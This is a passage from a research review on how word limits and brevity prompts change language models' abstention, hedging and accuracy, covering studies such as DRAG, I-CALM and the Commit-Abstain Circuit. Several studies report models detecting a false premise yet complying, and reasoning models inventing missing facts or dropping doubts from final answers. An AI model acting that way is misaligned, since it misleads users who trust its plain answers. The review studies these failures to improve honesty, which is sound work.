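| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
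| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The smallest model's results in Korean show why the separate comparisons are useful. Stopping its answer after one line lowered its result by 20 points, and giving it the menu raised the result by 19.5. Someone who compared only free answers with menu answers would have seen a loss of half a point and missed both effects.

The menu did not make the models better at judging when to decline. Across all the models, it turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, but 545 of those had contained no readable answer because of the early stop, and the menu forced the model to give one. Compared with free answers, the menu lowered abstention accuracy in five of the six rows, although "None" was always an option. Accuracy on the requests that needed a tool rose in all six. The smaller models, at least, became more inclined to name a tool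 whether or not one was suitable.

The early stop made almost no difference to abstention for the 4B model, but it raised accuracy in English from 12.9% to 66.6% on requests that needed a tool. It helped because, when the model had more space, it tended to name several tools, which Lee scored as wrong.

These models are tiny by current standards. Lee also had them continue raw text instead of using the chat format their developers document, and notes that the chat format produced far fewer unreadable replies. The 20-point loss shows how much an early stop can hurt a weak model, but we can infer little from it about the size of the loss in a typical product.

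### When brevity helps

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that short answers can be more accurate. Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of them. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models under different instructions, including one that asked for a brief solution, for example in under 50 words, and one that asked for the answer alone.

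| Instruction | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief answer | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% |

Asking for brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1. The large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 ahead on the mathematics problems, and from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead on a set of university-level and school science problems. Hakim attributes this to large models elaborating too much and introducing errors as they go. Under the brief prompt, their median response fell from 197 tokens to 78.

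The direction of this result is plausible, but the study probably overstates its size. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them. Some of those failures presumably happened by chance with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt would have raised the large models' scores. Testing a new prompt of the same length that didn't ask for brevity would have shown how much of the gain came from being brief. The two reversals also rest on only 13 mathematics problems and 11 science problems.

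The prompts also differed in more than length. For multiple-choice questions, the standard prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief prompt also asked for the letter of the chosen option, so part of the gain may come from answers that were easier for the scoring software to parse.

The reading test, BoolQ, was the exception. The large models trailed by 23.5 points under the standard prompt and by 24.3 under the brief one. Hakim suggests that these questions need elaboration because the reader has to connect several sentences of a passage. But the standard BoolQ prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief one also asked for a reason, in ten words or fewer. The "brief" prompt therefore allowed a longer answer than the standard one, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of brevity.

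All seven models in the second stage date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to do any reasoning in the visible answer. This may be why a brief solution worked better than the answer alone. A current model could do that reasoning in hidden text instead.

Hakim measured accuracy, not whether models expressed doubt, so the results don't conflict with those of Phare or Chen and colleagues. A request for brevity could make a model right more often and also less likely to object when a question is misleading. The large models still got a third of the problems wrong under the brief prompt, and the study doesn't show whether they warned that those answers might be wrong.

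### Too little room, or an instruction to comply?

If models stop objecting because they lack room, a looser limit should help. Short corrections should survive more often than long ones, and a cut-off the model isn't told about should suppress corrections as much as a stated limit does. But models may instead treat a limit as a sign that the user wants only what they asked for. In that case, even a generous limit should suppress corrections, and so should other instructions to stick to the task.

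The tests of different word limits mostly favour the second explanation. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more false premises at 1,000 words than at 50, even though 1,000 words leaves enough room to point out a wrong date. They may have treated the larger number as a request for a full essay that accepts the premise. GPT-5.1 and Grok fit the first explanation better, since they accepted fewer false premises at the largest limit than at the smallest.

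Another experiment by Chen and colleagues kept the limit at 50 words and changed the other instructions. With a mild instruction to stick to the task, GPT-5.1 accepted 18.3% of the premises without a hedge. When told to state everything as fact, with no caveats, it accepted 90.0%. The figure was 38.0% under a more extreme prompt to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise. The researchers suggest that this wording triggered the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Because the limit was the same each time, a lack of space can't explain the differences, and 50 words were evidently enough for a correction.

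The kinds of error that models accepted support the same conclusion. When Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, received the requests inside a task, it accepted 54.2% of the false dates without a hedge, even though dates are among the easiest errors to correct because the model can just write the right year. It accepted only 28.2% of the false attributions, such as crediting someone with another person's achievement, which often take more words to correct.

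Chen and colleagues also studied 134 premises that this smaller model corrected when they came alone but accepted inside a task. They measured the probability the model assigned to the words of each false claim and found it nearly the same in both settings (a correlation of 0.96). They conclude that the model detects the error even inside a task but complies anyway. The measurement alone doesn't establish that, because a model can assign a sentence low probability without representing it as false. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they added a fixed pattern, calculated from examples of correcting and complying, to the internal state of one of the model's middle layers. On the same 134 prompts, the model then corrected or questioned 58.2% of the premises, up from none. The change also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

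Lee tested the missing case, a cut-off that the model doesn't know about. The prompt never changed, so the smallest model's 20-point loss in Korean came from too little room rather than from a new instruction. The 4B model lost almost nothing. Room therefore matters when a weak model is cut off before it reaches its answer. For the more capable models that Chen and colleagues tested, the instruction seems to matter more.

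This explanation does not fully account for two results. A general request to be brief did only a quarter as much harm as a word limit, but the two should do about equal harm if models simply obey a wish for brevity. A specific number may make the request look more like an order for a finished piece of text, though nobody has tested that. Telling the model to check facts also helped less than this explanation would lead us to expect. When Chen and colleagues added such an instruction to the system prompt, Qwen3.5-9B corrected or questioned only 20.5% of the 134 premises, and LLaMA3.1-8B, another small open model, did not improve at all.

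A better experiment would vary the word limit and the permission to correct mistakes separately. Researchers could set limits of 10, 50 and 500 words, plus no limit, and test each with and without the sentence "If the request contains a mistake, correct it first". If models lack room, a higher limit should help even without that sentence, and the sentence should do little at ten words. If models are complying, the sentence should help at every limit, and a higher limit should do little without it.

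Another condition could cut off the output without mentioning a limit, as Lee did, to measure the effect of space alone. The requests should include both errors that take one word to correct and invented events that take a whole sentence to correct. They should also include true premises, since a model that objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The same design would work for testing whether models say "I don't know", with obscure questions in place of false premises.

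One earlier result suggests that permission to abstain will matter. Moon's instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" made abstention far more common, presumably because it listed abstention as an acceptable reply.

### Telling the model to hedge

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, tested an instruction to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may" or "evidence suggests" instead of stating facts directly. They gave 40 questions that called for detailed answers to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small models from 2024, with and without this instruction. GPT-4o then compared the answers side by side.

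The hedging instruction set no limit on length or detail, but it lowered comprehensiveness ratings by 26.4% for Llama and 26.8% for Qwen. GPT-4o preferred the answer without the instruction in 95% of the comparisons for Llama and in all of them for Qwen. GPT-4o rated depth and usefulness, but not whether the hedges fell on the doubtful claims. The instruction also asked for hedges on everything, including facts the models knew well, so the result is evidence against blanket hedging but not against hedging only the doubtful claims.

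Other harmless-looking instructions had similar effects. Telling Qwen to leave out openings such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. The researchers think training ties a model's thorough answers to a few familiar patterns, and an unusual instruction makes it give a minimal reply instead. When they banned commas or the word "the", the models kept much more of their original length if they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to follow the ban. Llama kept 96% of its length this way, compared with 49% when it had to follow the ban from the start. The researchers did not try this two-step method with the hedging instruction.

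## How can a few words express doubt?

A short answer has room for one or perhaps two signs of doubt, so the choice of sign matters more than in a long reply. The table compares five forms for the question about Mark Bils's date of birth. A plain guess, such as "May 19, 1958", takes three words.

| Form | Example | Words | What the reader learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | I don't know | 3 | The model won't commit to an answer | It throws away the year, which the model knew |
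| Hedge word | Probably May 19, 1958 | 4 | The date may be wrong | Readers disagree about how much doubt "probably" expresses and can't tell which part is doubtful |
| Numerical confidence | May 19, 1958 (30%) | 4 | The chance that the whole date is right | The number may be badly off, and it doesn't show which part is doubtful |
| List of alternatives | March 22, May 19 or August 15, 1958 | 8 | The candidates, and the year they share | The true date may be missing |
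| Coarser answer | 1958 | 1 | The year | The user may need the day, or assume that the model knows it |

All five fit into ten words, and only the list comes close to the limit. The number of words therefore rarely settles the choice.

### Why "probably" is ambiguous

People disagree about how strong a hedge word is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models put uncertainty into words, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An error penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, so two people who read the same "possible" could make opposite decisions.

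Averages hide much of this disagreement. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles values from older studies of human readers, two of which put "likely" at 72% and about 70%. But in the second study, the middle half of the readings ran from 55% to 85%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or when its consequences are severe, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*.

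One remedy is a standard scale of phrases. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) names five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", that people interpret similarly enough for doctors and intelligence analysts to build such scales on them. The five include "possible", despite its wide range. A scale probably works best when readers can see its definitions, but a ten-word answer has no room for them.

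Hedge words also don't show which part of an answer is in doubt, as in Ellinger and Groh's example of Einstein's birthday. Suppose a model is 60% sure of "March 10, 1879". It might be certain of the month and year and 60% sure of the day, or it might be about 84% sure of each part independently (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.6). Someone who needs only the year can rely on it completely in the first case, but would be wrong about one time in six in the second. Neither "Probably March 10, 1879" nor "March 10, 1879 (60%)" distinguishes the two cases.

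The position of a hedge can show which part of an answer is in doubt. "1958, probably May 19" has the same four words as "Probably May 19, 1958" but limits the doubt to the day and month. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people who made decisions with a model's help, some participants said that marks on individual words guided them to the parts that needed checking.

### How readers respond to hedges

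People also tend to read an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose whether to rely on an assistant's answer or look it up. They relied on both confidently worded answers and plain ones, such as "The answer is (A)", nearly 90% of the time. When the answer contained a hedge, they looked it up about 90% of the time. So when a word limit makes a model drop its hedges, as Chen and colleagues observed, a doubtful answer can look certain.

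Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how hedges affect people's decisions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

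| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The two sample phrases have seven words each, so a first-person hedge need not be longer than an impersonal one. The evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak, though, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups.

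The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right. Hedges still helped, apparently by making people more careful. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged answers. A hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Someone talking to a voice assistant while driving can't check answers so easily and would probably benefit less. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

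In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. They varied the answer's length and its hedge ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). The shortest replies gave only the hedge and the answer, with a median of nine words. The longest added explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words depending on the model.

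People gave lower estimates when the model said it was not sure. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, a bias that short answers at least avoid. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with nine-word replies, where chance is 50%.

Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the hedge happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to find a better answer. Together with the results from Kim and colleagues, this suggests that a hedge is most useful to people who can look for the answer elsewhere.

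A model's own hedges may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in replies from Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The count ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure of how much the meaning varied across repeated samples did so 69% of the time. The hedge count was more useful for questions that have no answer, identifying about half of them. Newer models may hedge more accurately, but software can also add the hedge, based on a better measure of confidence.

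### Numbers and lists

A percentage avoids disagreement over what "probably" means, but Kim and colleagues note that people often misread numerical probabilities, and that even experts do. Stated confidence can also be far too high, as GPT-4.1-mini's was on very hard questions. Readers may not take the figure literally either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people often treated uncertainty values as a general cue to check, and several participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at them.

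A list works best when there are few plausible answers. An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern gives the example of guessing who will win the Republican nomination. "Trump or DeSantis" is less informative than "Trump" but more likely to be right, and it is only two words longer. But lists can cause trouble in testing. Ellinger and Groh treat "either A or B" as an answer their method can't evaluate, even though it may contain useful information.

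### Precision in human estimates

Coarsening is the only one of the five forms that can both express doubt and shorten the answer. For example, a person asked how long a trip will take might say "four hours" instead of "3 hours 50 minutes". The rounded answer is shorter and sounds like an estimate.

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates of varying precision. One question asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. After learning that the true number was 159, participants chose between the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contains 159.

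The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure the error of a range relative to its width:

relative error = |true value − midpoint| / width

The error, measured from the midpoint of the range and divided by its width, is |159 − 145| / 10 = 1.4 for "140–150" and |159 − 175| / 250, or about 0.06, for "50–300". The wide range is far more accurate on this measure, but it is 25 times as wide, and most people did not think the gain in accuracy justified the extra width.

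People make the same trade-off when they give estimates. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 44 students 42 factual questions and let them choose how precise to be, for example by marking a century, a decade or a single year. Between 37% and 56% of the marked intervals were correct on each scale except the coarsest, which covered every possible answer, and the finest scale was as accurate as any of the others. If the students had always used the finest scale, only about 5% of their answers would have been correct. They evidently saved precise answers for questions they knew more about.

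However, when the researchers asked another group for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, only 43% of the ranges did. Yaniv and Foster suggest that listeners take the width of a range as a sign of how large an error to expect. They also point out that listeners can judge at once whether an estimate is informative, but may learn only later whether it was accurate. People who rate a model's answers without checking them could therefore favour invented details, although the experiments did not test this.

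People adjust the precision of their answers to balance accuracy against informativeness (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002), but sometimes they know so little that no answer is both informative and likely to be right. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers that were too precise to be reliable, even though they were free to choose vaguer ones. When "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid the conflict. A model similarly needs to be allowed both to answer less precisely and to abstain.

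### How DRAG finds the right level of detail

A test can reward less specific answers only if its answer key includes them. Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA QA, which gives each question a list of acceptable answers from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. The researchers produced the lists by giving a language model the original answer and short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database. The test has 12,452 questions, with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each.

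An answer counts as accurate if it matches any item on the list. Its informativeness depends on its position i:

informativeness = exp(−k(i − 1))

The first item scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. The constant k sets how quickly the score falls. With k = 0.5, for example, "Essex" scores 0.61 and "England" 0.37.

The same paper introduces Decoding with Response Aggregation, or DRAG, which chooses a level of detail without retraining the model:

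1. **Sample answers.** The model answers the question several times, with some randomness. Asked where someone was born, it might say Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin.
2. **Find what they share.** A language model looks for the most specific answer consistent with all of the samples. Here, all three cities are in Germany.
3. **Return the shared answer.** The user sees "Germany". If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, the user sees "IDK", for "I don't know".

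A majority vote would have returned "Hamburg" and hidden the disagreement. DRAG can instead be too sensitive to disagreement, since a single stray answer can make the result vaguer. More samples, or more random ones, tend to produce coarser answers.

### What DRAG gains

Yona and colleagues reported in 2024 that DRAG increased accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average. This is the difference between DRAG's score when answers at any level of detail are accepted and its score when only the finest level is accepted. For ordinary answers, the difference was only about 5 points, because the models rarely gave a coarse answer.

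The gain is smaller when the methods are compared under the same marking. The medium-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, got about 50% of the questions wrong when it answered normally. When told it could say "IDK", it got roughly 36% wrong but abstained on 20%. With DRAG, it made about as many errors as with the "IDK" prompt but abstained on only 7%. It also gave correct but coarser answers to 20% of the questions, up from 5%.

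By subtraction, exact correct answers fell from about 45% to 37% with DRAG, and to 39% with the "IDK" prompt. DRAG therefore makes some exact correct answers coarser. If an exact correct answer earns one point, a coarser correct one earns half a point and an error loses one point, the model would score about −2.5 per hundred questions normally, 5.5 with the prompt and 11 with DRAG. DRAG scores higher than the prompt as long as a coarser correct answer is worth more than about 0.13 points.

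In 2026, Ellinger and Groh retested DRAG on newer models with questions about dates and places of birth and death, taking 20 samples per question. They compared it with a much simpler method that cuts every answer to a fixed level, such as the year or the country. In the table, a correct answer earns up to 100 points depending on how informative it is, an error loses 100 and an abstention scores 0.

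| Model | Dates, normal | Dates, DRAG | Dates, fixed level | Places, normal | Places, DRAG | Places, fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | −34.1 | −34.7 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 16.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 |

DRAG improved six of the eight scores, but for dates the fixed level did better with three of the four models. The comparison somewhat favors the fixed level, because the researchers chose the best level after seeing the test results. Still, a developer whose form needs only a rough date might do well to ask for just the year. For places, DRAG beat the fixed level with every model except the smallest, which sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining its answers.

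An even easier method is to ask the model to choose a level of detail that suits its confidence. This worked well with PaLM 2. In the 2026 tests, a similar prompt raised Gemma's scores by about 10 points for dates and 14 for places, but no smaller model gained more than 4 points on either.

A system can also find the right level of detail without repeated sampling. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), the model writes increasingly vague versions of a claim and states its confidence in each. Software then keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. If a model states 30% confidence in Bils's full date of birth and 95% in the year, a threshold of 85% selects "1958". This method depends on the stated confidence being reasonable. Conformal methods can choose the level of detail with a statistical guarantee, and fine-tuning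 can teach a model to give the coarser answer directly.

### Objections to coarser answers

A coarse answer can be true without showing any knowledge. For example, "Earth" is a correct answer to any question about where a person was born. Yona and colleagues tried to keep such answers off their lists, but about 6% of a sample they checked by hand were still trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. Marking schemes can reward such answers. When Ellinger and Groh ranked any correct answer above an abstention and any abstention above an error, generic answers such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model tested. Scoring informativeness largely solves this problem, because an answer that rules out almost nothing then scores almost nothing, and the model does about as well by abstaining.

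Lucky guesses are harder to exclude. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. With DRAG, accuracy stayed fairly steady even for obscure subjects when coarser answers counted. The researchers take this as evidence that models encode broad facts about these subjects, but some of the accuracy may come from such guesses. A correct guess still helps the user, though it makes the model's knowledge look greater than it is.

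A coarser answer can also omit what the user needs. "1958" is enough to work out whether someone has reached retirement age, but not to send a birthday card on the right day. No general measure of informativeness can account for this, because the value of each detail depends on the user's purpose. If the purpose is clear and requires the exact day, the model should abstain or say what is missing. For example, it could answer "1958, day unknown", which has three words, the same number as the original guess.

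The most difficult objection to coarse answers is that they can hide doubt. People rely on plain statements about as often as on confident ones, so they will probably treat "1958" as certain. They can reasonably do so if the model has good grounds for the year, but some may assume that it could also give the day. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that wide ranges reveal more uncertainty than narrow ones, so a reader may notice the doubt in "1955–1960". A single year doesn't look like a range. It seems vague in reply to "What is his date of birth?" but complete in reply to "What year was he born?" If the year is in doubt, the model can say "probably 1958" or give a coarser answer, such as "the late 1950s".

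Coarsening does not help with errors that the model repeats. If the model has learned a false date and gives it in every sample, DRAG finds no disagreement and returns that date in full. A hedge or a percentage based on agreement between samples would fail in the same way.

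## Can a model tell that it is unsure before it answers?

A hedge, a coarser answer or an "I don't know" is only as reliable as the measure of doubt it is based on. Software can get this measure from a language model in four main ways, all hidden from the user, so the visible answer can stay short.

| Signal | How software gets it | Extra work per question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none | Access to those probabilities |
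| Agreement among samples | Collects several answers and compares them | Several more answers | Nothing special |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number | A few tokens or one more request | Nothing special |
| Probe | Reads the model's internal activations | Almost none after training | Access to the model's internals and labelled examples |

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Extra tokens usually lower this product, so long answers look more doubtful than short ones. The geometric mean, here the cube root of 0.36 or about 0.71, corrects for length. Token probabilities aren't available for some commercial models. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could use them with an open Llama model, but not with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

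Agreement among samples costs more. In the DRAG example, a model asked for a birthplace answered Hamburg twice, Bonn once and Berlin once. The simplest measure is the share of the most common answer, 50%. Another measure, semantic entropy, also reflects how the remaining answers are spread. Software first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "1958" and "in 1958" count as one. If p is the share of samples in each group, then in its simplest form

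semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The birthplace answers have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Four identical answers would score 0, and four different ones would score 2.

Variation in meaning between a model's answers to the same question was a useful sign of wrong answers in tests by Tomani and colleagues, but semantic entropy, which measures this variation, is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten models in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. It ranked unanswerable questions as more doubtful than answerable ones only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model may invent the same answer every time, which keeps its semantic entropy low.

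The model can state its confidence as a number, which software can remove before the user sees the reply. A variant called P(True) measures the probability the model gives to the option for "correct" when asked whether its answer is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates whether the model knows the answer before it has given one.

Moon compared P(True), which checks a finished answer, and P(IK), which is asked beforehand, with the small models' own decisions under a stated scoring rule. For the same number of abstentions, the models' own decisions withheld about 7 more correct answers per hundred abstentions than P(True) would have. P(IK) was no better than the models' own decisions. Checking a finished answer therefore seems more useful than asking beforehand, but the results varied widely between models and changed with the grading method.

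A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as they process text. After training on labelled examples, such as answerable and unanswerable questions, it can flag a question before the model writes anything. However, a probe may learn quirks of its training questions. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, adjusted a probe on Qwen3-14B to raise few false alarms on school mathematics. As the model reasoned, the probe wrongly flagged 6% of the solvable problems in a similar test, but 41% of those in a different set of mathematics questions.

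### How early the model commits

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the point at which a model chooses between answering and abstaining. They used ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some questions had no known answer, and others came with a text that left out a fact needed to answer them.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives a score to every token it could write. The researchers compared the best score for a token that could begin an ordinary answer with the best score for one that could begin an abstention, such as "Unsure":

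margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, so in these models the choice was nearly always set before the first visible word. But the replies were at most 256 tokens long, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In pairs with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on about a third of the answerable ones.

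The researchers looked for the source of the choice by attaching an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP sublayer, the two main kinds of component in a model's layers. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates open in one run and shut in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains 2% to 12% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

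The components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the components favouring abstention often act too late and too weakly to reverse the model's earlier tendency to answer.

Their interventions support this only in part. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more cautious but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Removing the answering components unexpectedly switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The researchers found that the models need these components to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, so the components evidently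 do more than push towards an answer.

A small classifier trained on the circuit's activations made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier trained on random components outside the circuit was also right only about 69% of the time. But an existing probe that reads ordinary activations reached about 79%, so most of the gain doesn't require finding the circuit. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are especially likely when the answer is a short fact, such as Mark Bils's date of birth.

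### Having a signal and acting on it

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty for errors rose, as it should, since a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. Their mistake was to keep answering. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini followed the threshold rule, applied to its own stated confidence, only 26% of the time. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Applying the rule with software raised the scores of GPT-5-mini and the other nine models.

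A model may act on a different signal from the one it states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold in the prompt rose, but its measured confidence in its best option predicted whether it abstained far better than the threshold did. GPT-4o therefore seems to act on its doubt, but mostly by its own standard rather than the prompt's.

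Decisions also hardly followed the threshold in Moon's November 2026 test. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points unless the prompt named "I abstain" as a reply. One model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded more clearly to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right, but their decisions about their own answers still barely changed.

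Moon also directly tested how brevity affects abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a request for a brief reply lowered average abstention from 20% to 9%. The instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" also undid nearly all the abstention that Moon had trained into another model. These models are small, but Chen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with false premises.

Zong and colleagues had more success with I-CALM, a prompt that rewards abstention. The model must give a confidence score, and the prompt sets the reward at 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also lists five principles, including making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess to see whether abstaining had avoided an error. The table shows results on PopQA, in percent. The last column gives the selective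 risk when software selects the same share of questions to answer, taking those with the highest stated confidence.

| Model | Coverage, plain prompt | Selective risk, plain prompt | Coverage, I-CALM | Selective risk, I-CALM | Selective risk, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9 | 44.4 | 70.6 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3 | 68.3 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 57.1 |

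GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong but only 19% of those it would have got right. Software did slightly better with GPT-5 mini but clearly worse with Llama. Under the announced payoffs, all three models still answered too often. Always abstaining would have earned 0.4 points per question, while I-CALM earned about 0.34 with GPT-5 mini, 0.37 with Gemini and 0.21 with Llama.

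Asking the model for its confidence prevented excessive abstention. Without that part of the prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain was even less reliable, and made Llama abstain on 99.8% of the questions.

In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 left selective risk almost unchanged, at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 28.5%. Since a correct answer earns only 1 point, the model should never answer when abstaining earns 40, yet it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. The model responds to the size of the reward, but not as it would if it were maximizing its expected score.

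### Does hidden reasoning help?

Hidden reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a missing fact before it writes a ten-word answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this leads to more abstention, using 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

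The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were trained from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on unanswerable questions. They often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

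The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. The final answer could run to about 4,000 tokens, so lack of space can't explain this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too strongly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this. Treating every doubt in the reasoning as a reason to abstain produced more false alarms, because models such as s1.1 learn to write "Wait" and criticize their own work even on questions they can answer.

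Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, got a more favourable result by having software decide whether to show a model's answer. They gave two reasoning models, R1-32B and s1-32B, 30 hard mathematics problems and forced them to reason for between 500 and 8,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, the software added "Wait". The software then calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens and showed the answer only if confidence exceeded a threshold. Every answer was a three-digit number, so differences in answer length could not distort the comparison.

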